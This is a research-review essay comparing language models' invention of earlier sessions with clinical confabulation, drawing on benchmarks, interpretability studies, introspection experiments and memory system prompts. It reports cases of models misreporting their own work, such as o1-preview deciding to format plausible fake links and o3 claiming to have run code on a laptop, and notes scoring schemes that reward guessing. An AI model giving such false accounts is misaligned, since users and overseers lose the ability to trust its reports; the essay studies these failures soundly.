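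When adding a sentence that refers to missing examples improves a model's performance, Taveekitworachai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hallucinated examples and benefited from them. They proposed using such prompts to measure how prone a model is to hallucination. Their interpretation is hard to accept because PaLM 2 often answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and still improved, so it can't have written out any invented examples first. The added sentence may simply have made the models treat the question more like an exam. The results show that most of these models carried on with a task when the instructions referred to missing text, but not that they made up what was missing.

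The researchers found several cases in which GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro responded that the section was missing. They think Gemini Pro lost most of its trivia score because it refused to answer for this reason. If so, it was marked down for accurately reporting what was in its context window.

Later work suggests that the problem has shrunk but persists. Claude Mythos Preview invented material for about one prompt in 16 on Anthropic's missing-context test, a stricter version of the same idea that counts only actual inventions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites large evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer when a question rested on a false premise or lacked necessary context. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably fix this.

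### Scoring that rewards a guess

Gemini Pro's trivia score illustrates a wider problem with how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, who should therefore never leave a question blank.

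Suppose that a test included the student's question about Tuesday, and that the model had a 10% chance of guessing the decision. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for guessing is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × L

| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score for the 10% guess | Score for "I don't know" | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
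|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | 0 | 90% |

Under ordinary grading, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Deducting one ninth of a point for a wrong answer makes the two equal, and any larger deduction makes abstaining the better choice. A test designer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t should deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points.

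Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods and to decide which version of a model to release. Adding a few tests for hallucination can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing.

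A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds a test of four leading models of the time on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The paper reports one score that ignores errors and another that subtracts a point for each one, so readers can work out how often each model was right, was wrong or abstained.

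| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but all four models also gave fewer right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. When each error carried a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

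This is good evidence that common scores reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the scores made the models guess, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train two models under different scoring and compare them. In a separate part of the experiment, they told the models about the penalties. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when a mistake lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that is told the penalty and still guesses too much must be overestimating its chances of being right, so the reward for guessing can't be the only problem.

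The argument also needs another step to apply to the student's question. No ordinary benchmark asks what a particular user decided last Tuesday, and the chance of guessing it is far below 10%. If the chance were one in a thousand, a guess would earn a thousandth of a point on average, which is very little incentive. So the model would have to learn a general habit of guessing from exam questions and apply it to questions about the user's past. That seems plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The incentive is more direct in a benchmark like LongMemEval, where most questions do have an answer in the chat history. If a system's search fails to find it, "I have no record" scores zero and a guess might score something.

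### Failing to recognise ignorance

A model can abstain only if something in it detects that the information is missing. Anthropic's researchers looked for this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tracing how these features influenced one another. To their surprise, they found that the model declines by default and answers only when something overrides that default.

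1. When text arrives in chat format, it switches on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, strengthens them, and the model says that it doesn't know which sport he plays.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches on "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then says "basketball".

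To check that these features controlled the answer, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then said quite consistently that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers weakened the "known" features, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

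A few months earlier, Ferrando (2024) had reported a similar finding in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, using a different method. Some internal patterns indicated whether a model recognised an athlete or a film, and adjusting them could make it refuse questions about people and films it knew. The two findings support each other, but Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. Its researchers also had to adjust the features quite strongly to change an answer, and switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Jordan.

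It is unclear whether a question about an earlier session would trigger this circuit. "What did we decide about my thesis last Tuesday?" contains no names. If nothing in it switches on the "known" features, the default should hold and the model should say that it can't answer. But theses are a very familiar subject, and that familiarity might switch them on, as Karpathy's name did. The circuit seems to respond to whether a model recognises a thing, not whether it has a record of an event, so a model that recognises the subject of theses might answer even though it has no record of Tuesday's conversation.

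Researchers could test this by varying the topic. If familiarity suppresses the default, a model should be more likely to invent a session about a thesis on Michael Jordan than one about a thesis on Michael Batkin. That effect would also be one explanation for the OP-Bench results, in which memory stores made models worse at resisting false memories. A store that supplies the student's real thesis title and her supervisor's name makes the question look more familiar without adding anything about Tuesday.

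Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision to answer more generally, in ten open models from five companies. All of them are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it has a score for every token that could come first. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an admission of ignorance:

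Δ = (best score for starting an answer) − (best score for starting to abstain)

A Δ of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time, so the decision is largely settled before the model writes its first word.

The researchers tested the models on questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that required several documents, one of which they had removed. The last kind is the most similar to a memory store that lacks the right session. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. If you picked one of each at random, Δ would rank them correctly about 81% of the time on average, so the models detected that something was missing. Yet Δ favoured answering in 27% of the unanswerable cases, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

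Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that raised or lowered Δ, which made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while many of those that favoured abstaining acted only in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to reverse the decision. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstaining parts, wrong decisions to answer fell by about a third, but the models also declined 42% of the questions they could have answered, up from 32%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the wrong decisions to answer.

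A small classifier that read the activity of these parts outperformed the models' own decisions by 12 percentage points and declined far fewer answerable questions. This is the strongest evidence here that the models had usable information about what they lacked but failed to act on it.

These findings differ from Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstaining was the default, and familiarity overrode it. The ten open models first moved toward answering, and abstaining came as a late correction. The difference may come from how each company trains its models, or from the methods, since one team traced concepts such as names and the other measured whole components of the network. Which explanation applies to a missing session affects what a developer should fix. If familiarity is the cause, the model needs a better way to distinguish a known subject from a known event. If the correction is too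 weak, the model needs to give more weight to information it already has.

Some models have even stated that they lack the information and then ignored this. A user asked o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for more references about brownies. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should therefore format plausible ones. It had recognised the gap, and a person who did the same thing would be lying, so "confabulation" is an awkward term for this behaviour.

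### Steps the model can no longer read

The user in that exchange would have seen the references but not the reasoning. If the user had then asked whether the links were real, the model might not have had access to the reasoning either. Transluce suggested in its 2025 report on o3 that this lack of access could help explain why OpenAI's reasoning models misreport what they have done.

The version of o3 that Transluce tested had no tools for running code, but it often said it had run code. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave the user a number and said it had checked that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model blamed a copying error. Transluce found inventions like these more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1,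 which answer without a separate stage of reasoning.

Reasoning models write a long private text before each answer, and OpenAI's system removed that text from the conversation before the user's next message. If the user then asked how the model had found the prime, the context window contained the number but not the steps that led to it. The model would be in almost the same position as one asked about last Tuesday, because its answer could not depend on what those steps had been. It could admit that it no longer had its reasoning, or describe how people usually find primes, with a computer and some code.

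This is a good account of why the model could not correct itself, but it doesn't explain everything Transluce saw. There was no MacBook, so losing the private text wouldn't explain why the model first claimed to have used one. The models in the WildChat logs also claimed to have tested code, and they had no hidden reasoning to lose. Transluce listed other possible causes, including training that rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it, and practice with real tools, which could teach a model to describe using them even when they aren't available.

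Transluce hypothesized that models give false accounts because their earlier reasoning has been discarded. One way to test this would be to leave the reasoning in the context window and see whether the model gives fewer of them. If it still claimed to have used a laptop even when the reasoning was available, the missing text could not be the main cause.

### What researchers have tested on earlier sessions

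None of these studies changed a proposed cause and then counted how often a model invented an earlier session. The explanation that models accept false presuppositions has come closest to being tested directly. In both OP-Bench and the WildChat logs, models sometimes accepted a past they had no record of. That doesn't show that sycophancy is the reason, because a model that was only imitating human conversation would accept it too.

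Applying the other causes to invented pasts is an extrapolation. The evidence for imitation comes from unfinished sentences and mental arithmetic, and the evidence on scoring comes from factual questions. Anthropic tested its circuit on names, and Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on questions with missing facts or documents. The Nguyen study is the most relevant of those that looked inside a model because it included missing documents, but its models were small and nobody asked them about their own past. Discarded reasoning is the least tested cause, although it resembles a missing session more than an obscure birthday does, because it leaves a real gap in the record.

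Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by opening new sessions with a model that has no memory store and asking about last Tuesday in different ways. They could compare "Did we decide anything about my thesis?" with "What did we decide about my thesis?", which assumes that a decision was made. They could also state a penalty for mistakes to test the effect of scoring, and use famous and obscure thesis topics to test the effect of familiarity.

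## How far does the comparison with patients hold?

Nobody has established why a model invents an earlier session, so researchers can't simply match the cause to one found in patients. They can compare behaviour and ask whether each clinical explanation of confabulation has a counterpart in models. They also disagree about whether to use the word "confabulation" for models at all.

### The dispute over the word

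Most people call a model's false statements hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", by which they mean wrongly reconstructing details from existing knowledge and expectations without recognising the mistake. They admit that fewer people know the word.

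They also compare a model to the left half of the brain after damage to the right half, which can make people too literal and lead them to overestimate themselves. On this view, a person who checks the model's answers does the work of the right half. The analogy doesn't fit Korsakoff and frontal patients very well, because none of the five main accounts of their confabulation depends on which side of the brain is damaged.

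Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, also prefer the word, partly because it doesn't suggest that a model perceives anything. They consider it more neutral towards people with mental illness, and point out that it also covers healthy people, who often fictionalise details of a story without meaning to. They see some value in confabulation, since people use stories to make sense of incomplete information. To test whether false replies are more like stories than true ones, they trained a classifier to rate how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and ran it on three collections of dialogue. False replies averaged 0.62, 0.66 and 0.66, against 0.52, 0.56 and 0.64 for true ones. But people had written the original replies in the first collection, and the difference was smallest in the third, where ChatGPT had written the false replies, so this is weak evidence that models' inventions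 are especially story-like.

Sui and colleagues concede that "confabulation" and "hallucination" both come from psychiatry and make models sound human. "Confabulation" can suggest that a model believes what it writes, as Bortolotti's patient Henry did. It can also suggest that the model once had a healthy memory and lost it, but a model without a memory store is working as its developers intended. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that "hallucination" stigmatises people who hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead. That term doesn't imply that a model has a mind, but it is too broad to pick out invented sessions, because it also covers common myths that a model repeats from its training text.

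One objection to saying that models "confabulate" is that the word implies belief. Coltheart and Turner's definition answers this fairly well, because it doesn't require the speaker to feel certain. The word also suggests damage, which is harder to avoid, so anyone who uses it for models probably has to say they don't mean that the model is damaged.

Computer scientists have given "confabulation" technical meanings that nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that affects which tokens the software picks. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for answers that stay wrong no matter what anyone changes while the model is running, for example because the training text lacked the information.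 If the model has the information but fails to use it, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. In the classic example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question as an example of confabulation.

An invented session fits both technical definitions when the product has no memory store. If the student asks several times what she decided about her thesis, the model may well give different answers, and changing the seed or wording will produce the real decision only by luck. If the record is in the context window and the model fails to use it, the error is closer to a semantic illusion.

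Patients are harder to classify this way. Kopelman's patient C named two different men as US president, but both had held office in the 1970s, the decade he thought he was living in.

### Is the parallel with Korsakoff syndrome formal?

de Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, find the similarity mainly in behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with coherent material, and leading questions influence both, but the researchers consider the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, makes a much stronger claim. He writes that the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and a model's hallucinations "is not metaphorical—it is formal", and offers five comparisons.

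| Property | Korsakoff patient | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Fills gaps with familiar patterns | Predicts one token after another |
| Direction | Forward only, with no review of past events | Forward only, since each token depends on earlier ones |
| Conviction | Believes the memory | Writes fluently and confidently |
| Checking | Needs a caregiver | Needs a fact-checker |
| Root cause | Damage to the hippocampus | An architecture with no step for checking |

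The comparison of mechanisms is only partly right. Korsakoff patients leave many gaps unfilled, and much of what they say is a real memory from another time. Token prediction isn't specific to falsehoods either, since a model writes "I have no record of that" in the same way. But both patients and models draw on what usually happens, as when a patient says he had dinner at home as usual or a model describes a typical discussion about a thesis.

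Borrill is right that a model can't withdraw a token once the software has added it to the text. But people can't unsay a word either, and both can go back over what they have said. A reasoning model can draft an answer, find a mistake and correct it before the user sees anything. Patients can learn to check too, as those in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* apparently did. When a session is missing, the model has nothing to check its answer against, and being able to revise every word wouldn't change that.

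The row on conviction compares a patient's conviction with a model's fluency, which is a different thing. A patient shows conviction through actions, such as packing a suitcase to go home. A model's fluency doesn't show conviction, because the model can write just as fluently that it isn't sure.

Borrill's point about checking holds up best. A model can't work out what happened last Tuesday by thinking longer, so the student has to consult her own notes. But his claim that neither patients nor models can tell their own fabrications from legitimate output goes too far. Nguyen and colleagues found that models had usable information about what they lacked, and patients in the treatment trial became less sure of their remaining confabulations.

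The comparison is weakest for root causes. Korsakoff syndrome mainly damages parts of the brain other than the hippocampus, and Schnider reports that patients who act on their confabulations often have no hippocampal damage. A model's architecture can't be the whole cause either, because the same model gives a made-up answer to one question and "I don't know" to another.

A formal parallel would also need a rule that matches the parts of one system to the parts of the other and preserves how they interact. Borrill instead describes a general pattern in which a system commits changes in order, gets no reply about whether they make sense, signals success anyway, and can't detect the resulting errors. He says email and cloud storage fit this pattern too. A pattern that covers both Korsakoff patients and cloud storage is too general to explain what the patients have in common with language models.

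Borrill makes a more useful comparison elsewhere in the paper, to a philosophical puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday and give her a drug in between that erases the first waking. Whenever she wakes, she can't tell whether she has woken before. Borrill says any Claude session is in this condition. That is a good description of a model without a memory store, though Claude now has one by default on individual accounts. But Sleeping Beauty is perfectly rational and knows about the drug, so if anyone asked her about an earlier waking, she would say she couldn't know. Lacking a record doesn't force a model to invent one either.

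### Telling one's own words from the user's

The experiment closest to a clinical test concerns reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived or was told from what one produced oneself. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a task that psychologists use with people and gave it to six open models (four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4).

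1. The model receives either a pair of words or only the first word. If it receives both, it copies the second one. Otherwise it makes up a second word itself.
2. It rates how closely the two words are related.
3. It says whether the second word came from outside or from itself.
4. It rates its confidence in that answer from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the models completed all four steps for one pair before moving on to the next. Every model identified its own words 100% of the time. This is a modest result, because the model had only just written the word, which was still in its context.

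For supplied words, Llama 3.3 got 94% right when all the steps were in one message and 100% when the researchers spread them over four. The smaller Gemma 3 12B got only 48% right in the four-message version. At the copying stage, models often wrote a different word from the one they had received, and this error was the best predictor of a wrong answer about the source.

The second experiment added a delay. The model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then answered questions about where the words had come from. In half of the 4,800 runs, it was also told after each answer whether it was right.

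| When the questions came | Supplied words identified correctly | Self-generated words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Varied by model | 100% |
| After a delay, no feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| After a delay, all runs | 66.4% | 47.6% |

The delay reversed the advantage because the models mostly tended to say that a word had come from outside, which is the right answer for every supplied word, not because they had become good at recognising supplied words. Without feedback, they called 38.5% of their own words and 23.7% of the supplied words their own, a gap of about 15 percentage points. With feedback, the figures were 56.7% and 43.5%, a gap of about 13 points. Feedback made the models more likely to call a word their own but, on average, no better at telling the two kinds apart.

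Ranjan and colleagues separated this ability from the tendency to favour one answer with a standard measure:

d′ = z(share of own words called own) − z(share of supplied words called own)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model calls both kinds of word its own equally often, d′ is zero. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 scored about 2 on the shorter lists, which corresponds to about 84% right on each kind of word for a model that favours neither answer.

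The effect of feedback varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved to about 2.3 on the shorter lists, but it was now often more confident when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B fell to about −0.95, so it was systematically swapping the two answers. Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy the supplied words. Across all the delayed tests, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only a thousandth of a point, so a user could not have relied on confidence to tell them apart.

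Healthy people in similar experiments do well above chance but are far from perfect, and they too tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. The resemblance may be superficial, because a person has to work out the source from the memory itself, for instance from how much visual detail it contains, whereas a model can read it from the markers that separate the user's messages from its own. Ranjan and colleagues used their software's default context length. If that was too short for the longer runs, the early messages would have dropped out, and the models would have been guessing about text they could no longer read.

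The task also has little to do with the confabulations that patients act on. Schnider points out that tests of where a memory came from don't predict which patients will act on their confabulations. These tests require conscious effort and involve a different part of the frontal lobes from his own task, which tests whether people can tell if a memory concerns the present.

The results are most relevant to products with a memory store. Suppose the model suggests that the student drop her survey and later attributes the idea to her. It could then save a note that she decided to drop it, and a model reading the note in a later session would be unable to detect the mistake.

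### Words put in a model's mouth

Anthropic tested a related ability in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but they wrote the model's reply themselves, using a random word such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

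A model could work out that the forced reply "bread" was not its own by rereading the sentence and judging the word unlikely. To see whether it also used its earlier internal state, the researchers added the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's processing just before the forced reply. The text stayed the same, but the model accepted the word as its own more often. Adding the pattern after the forced reply, while the model was reading the question, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

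When the model accepted the forced word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. This closely resembles Henry's claim that his children were adopted, which Bortolotti calls a secondary confabulation because it defends an earlier false claim. The model was justifying something false too, but the researchers had planted it.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but the paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In another of its experiments, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time.

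Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar process in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the first words of its answer themselves: "Haggis is". They also told it to report afterwards whether somebody else had written the opening. For five of the eight topics tested, short openings like this reliably led the model to report an insertion.

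The researchers then replaced the model's stored record of the question with the record of a question asking it to describe haggis. The model no longer reported the insertion, apparently because the inserted opening now matched what it had been going to write about. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare its intention with its answer only when it has to report whether the opening was inserted. The patients in the treatment trial may have been similar, if the trial's researchers are right that the patients could check their memories but weren't doing so.

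A model can have useful information about itself and still give a false report. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied in its output that anyone had added a concept to its processing, although its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the last layers, which is reminiscent of the late and often ineffective correction towards abstaining that Nguyen and colleagues found.

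These abilities can't help a model with an earlier session, because a new session starts without the internal record of the earlier one.

### False notes that agents acted on

An agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions and reading the results. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied Reflexion, a design in which an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads its notes before trying again. They examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, attempting 134 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, with up to 15 tries at each task.

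The agent wrote at least one note for 50 of the tasks. For 16 of these, at least half the notes after the first were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes for those tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, and it kept pursuing the task in its notes for 14 attempts, although the simulation gave the agent the correct task at the start of each attempt.

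This looks like behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Schnider describes a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she was convinced that the court was expecting her. She should have been able to tell from the hospital around her that she was wrong, just as the agent should have been able to tell from the task description. In another failure, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp but spent its first three attempts following a search route from a previous room layout, which resembles acting on an old habit.

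But acting on a false idea means less in an agent than in a patient. A patient who packs a suitcase unprompted shows how seriously she takes the idea, whereas an agent has to choose an action at every step, whatever its notes contain. The agent's false idea was also written in notes that anyone could delete. When Dixit and colleagues deleted them before every attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try, after previously needing seven tries for one and eight for the other. It still failed the other 14, so the false notes were not the main reason it found most of these tasks so hard.

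The figure of 0 out of 121 doesn't show how often agents write false notes in general, because the researchers selected the 16 tasks for their repetitive notes. They also counted any note that failed to name the right object as a confabulation, so a true note that left the object out would count as one.

GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its notes on the same tasks. But it solved only two of the 16 tasks and made new mistakes, such as entering parts of its plan as if they were actions. Mistaking the whole task therefore looks like a weakness of the older model. Since both are far behind the best models of late 2026, the study is better evidence of how a false note can do harm than of how often it does so now.

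Dixit and colleagues also tried correcting the agent with evidence. A program extracted the actions that had failed and put them in the prompt, so the agent no longer had to diagnose the problem unaided. The therapists in the treatment trial did something similar when they showed patients the original material along with each correction. With the new prompt, the agent named the right object in 86% of its notes and solved three of the 16 tasks. But the prompt also repeated the task description, which may account for much of the improvement in the notes.

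### Do the five clinical accounts apply to models?

The patients in the clinical accounts all have a past and still remember parts of it. C got full marks on questions about his childhood and none on questions about his recent life. His relatives could in principle say when most of his stories had been true. A model without a memory store has no such past from which to recall events at the wrong time, and nobody can trace a session it invents to a real one.

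C did believe that he had already met various staff members and medical students when he had not, which is very close to a model accepting a session that never happened. But a model usually gets the idea of an earlier session from the user's question.

**Embarrassment.** There is no good evidence that models feel embarrassed, but training that rewards confident answers can also push them to answer confidently. That training happens long before anyone asks the model about a past event, whereas a patient's embarrassment would arise on hearing the question.

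Patients and models differ more on questions that nobody could answer. Many patients who confabulate about yesterday still decline to answer such questions. For a model with no stored memories, "What did we decide last Tuesday?" is equally unanswerable, yet most of the models in OP-Bench tended to go along with things the user had never told them.

There are exceptions on both sides. C answered some of the unanswerable questions, saying, for instance, that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Models often decline to answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Michael Batkin.

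**Searching and checking.** This account applies well to products with a memory store. A product's search can return a note from the wrong session, and the model can fail to notice that the note doesn't answer the question. De Boer and colleagues use the term "editor" for the check that patients lack, and they think models have only rudimentary self-monitoring.

When a model has a memory store, developers have an advantage over neurologists because they can read exactly what the search returned and tell whether the search or the check went wrong. A model without a store has nothing to search, so only the failure to check remains.

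**Reality filtering.** A missing session doesn't resemble a failure of reality filtering either, because it leaves no old memory for the model to mistake for a current one. But an outdated note could lead to the same error. Suppose the student's store records that she is planning a survey, but she dropped the idea in a session that the store missed. A model that asks how the survey is going has mistaken an old plan for a current one, much like the patient who wanted to go home and feed a son who had grown up. The model may not be at fault, though, if nothing in the note or the current session suggests that the plan has changed.

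Researchers could test models more directly by giving them Schnider's recognition task with words in place of pictures.

de Boer and colleagues suggest a link between dopamine and temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the software allows when it picks tokens. Schnider's group found that healthy people made more false positives on a hard version of his task after taking a drug that the body turns into dopamine than after taking one that blocks it. A high temperature can also increase a model's errors. But de Boer and colleagues regard this as a loose analogy, and lowering the temperature can't restore a missing record. Ranjan and colleagues set it to zero, and their models still confused their own words with the user's.

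**A disturbed sense of time.** Dalla Barba's patients mistake their habits for single events, and a model's inventions can look similar. For example, a model may write "We agreed to narrow the question", which students and supervisors often do. But unlike the patients' habits, the model's patterns come from other people's lives.

The patient TA confabulated about his own life but not about the wider world, which fits this account well. But the models in OP-Bench showed a similar split. They resisted false facts much better than false memories, probably just because their weights contain nothing about the user. Since this pattern can arise without a disturbed sense of time, TA's answers are slightly weaker evidence for such a disturbance than they first appear.

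**Wishes and self-image.** This account fits models worst. No study here suggests that a model invents sessions it would like to have had. Sycophancy could make the invented sessions more pleasant, but they would then reflect what the user wants to hear. Researchers could test for this by checking whether models invent more praise for the student's thesis than her real sessions contain.

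## Which prompts and memory designs make models report gaps honestly?

The therapists in the 2017 treatment trial told patients that giving no answer was better than guessing. A developer can put similar advice in a system prompt. The best evidence that such advice can work comes from a study of a different kind of confabulation, in which a model made up a life story for itself.

### Telling a model that it has no past

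*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) studied how chatbots invent life stories to build rapport. In the test conversations, a user shared a personal experience and asked the model to respond in kind. The model claimed to have pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, or a recent breakup. Chen counts every such claim as fabricated because a model has no life story.

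The model invented a past on about 40% of turns. It did so in 39% of its written reasoning and 36% of its replies, so little appeared in one but not the other. An earlier attempt found almost no inventions, but there the user pressed the model for support and didn't invite it to talk about itself. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the user asks for. It also depends on the role the model is given, since the rate was 22% with a plain assistant prompt.

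Chen then added an instruction that the model has no past, and the rate fell from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule had no such effect, so the content of the instruction mattered, not just the presence of an extra rule. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). But Chen doesn't name the model, print the instruction or say how many turns the test included, so readers can't tell how widely the result applies. It is also unknown whether the invented stories made users more dependent on the model, because the evidence from 19 pairs of dialogues was almost evenly balanced.

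A question about last Tuesday resembles Chen's test in that the model has nothing to draw on and a short, true statement about its situation would be enough. "You have no past" is true in every chat, so a model can always obey it and be right, but "You have no memory of earlier sessions" becomes false as soon as a product places saved text from those sessions in the context window. A model that obeyed it would then produce false denials. Chen's test included no true life stories, so it couldn't detect this harm.

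Another difference is that Chen's user invited the model to talk about itself, whereas the student asserts that something happened and expects to hear what it was. That could make the model more likely to invent an answer for her, unless models have learned a stock denial from their training text.

Another of Chen's experiments suggests that an instruction may come too late. In three small open models, a system prompt set up a close, dependent relationship with the user, which persisted after Chen replaced the prompt with a generic one. Messages that pushed the relationship in one direction kept their effect until Chen deleted them from the conversation. If an invented session has the same lasting effect, though Chen didn't test this, an instruction might prevent the first invention but do little once the model has written "We agreed to drop the survey" and the user has replied.

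Nobody appears to have published a direct test of instructions about earlier sessions, in which a model gets the same question about a past session with and without the instruction. O'Brien and colleagues found WildChat users who asked about earlier sessions, but the researchers were reading old logs and couldn't change what the chatbot had been told.

### What system prompts say about memory

*REMORA* (2026) describes a prototype voice assistant that helps people recall events from their own lives. Its prompt tells the model to answer only from the memories that the search returned, to say that a memory is not available if the answer isn't there, and not to invent personal details. A second prompt tells the model to cut its answer down to what the user needs and remove unnecessary explanation. This could make its reports of gaps less informative. For example, the model might shorten "I have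 notes from Monday but none from Tuesday" to "That memory is not available", although the second prompt also tells it to preserve accuracy.

*MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems, uses a prompt that instructs the model to restate the memories it relied on or state that it used none. If the model gave a detailed account of a past session and then added "I used no memories", the user would at least have a warning. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a prompt for the memory system Mem0 does nearly the opposite. It instructs the model not to list its memories and to "proceed as usual" if none is relevant. That may be fine in a game of hangman, but a model asked about a session missing from its memory might respond by inventing one.

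Less is known about the wording in commercial assistants. Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026) that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat apps. Its prompts have changed along with the product. According to Willison, the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4 had the model tell unhappy users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation".

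Later that year Claude gained tools for searching past chats, so it could no longer accurately say that it had no memory of them. Two unofficial copies of later prompts include rules against such denials. Adversa AI's *Claude 4.5 original system prompt* (2026) includes the rule "Never claim lack of memory". A copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt on the documentation host Mintlify tells Claude to ignore earlier instructions that say it has no access to previous conversations. Anthropic hasn't confirmed either text. If they are accurate, the first rule goes too far, because after an unsuccessful search the honest answer is that the model has no record.

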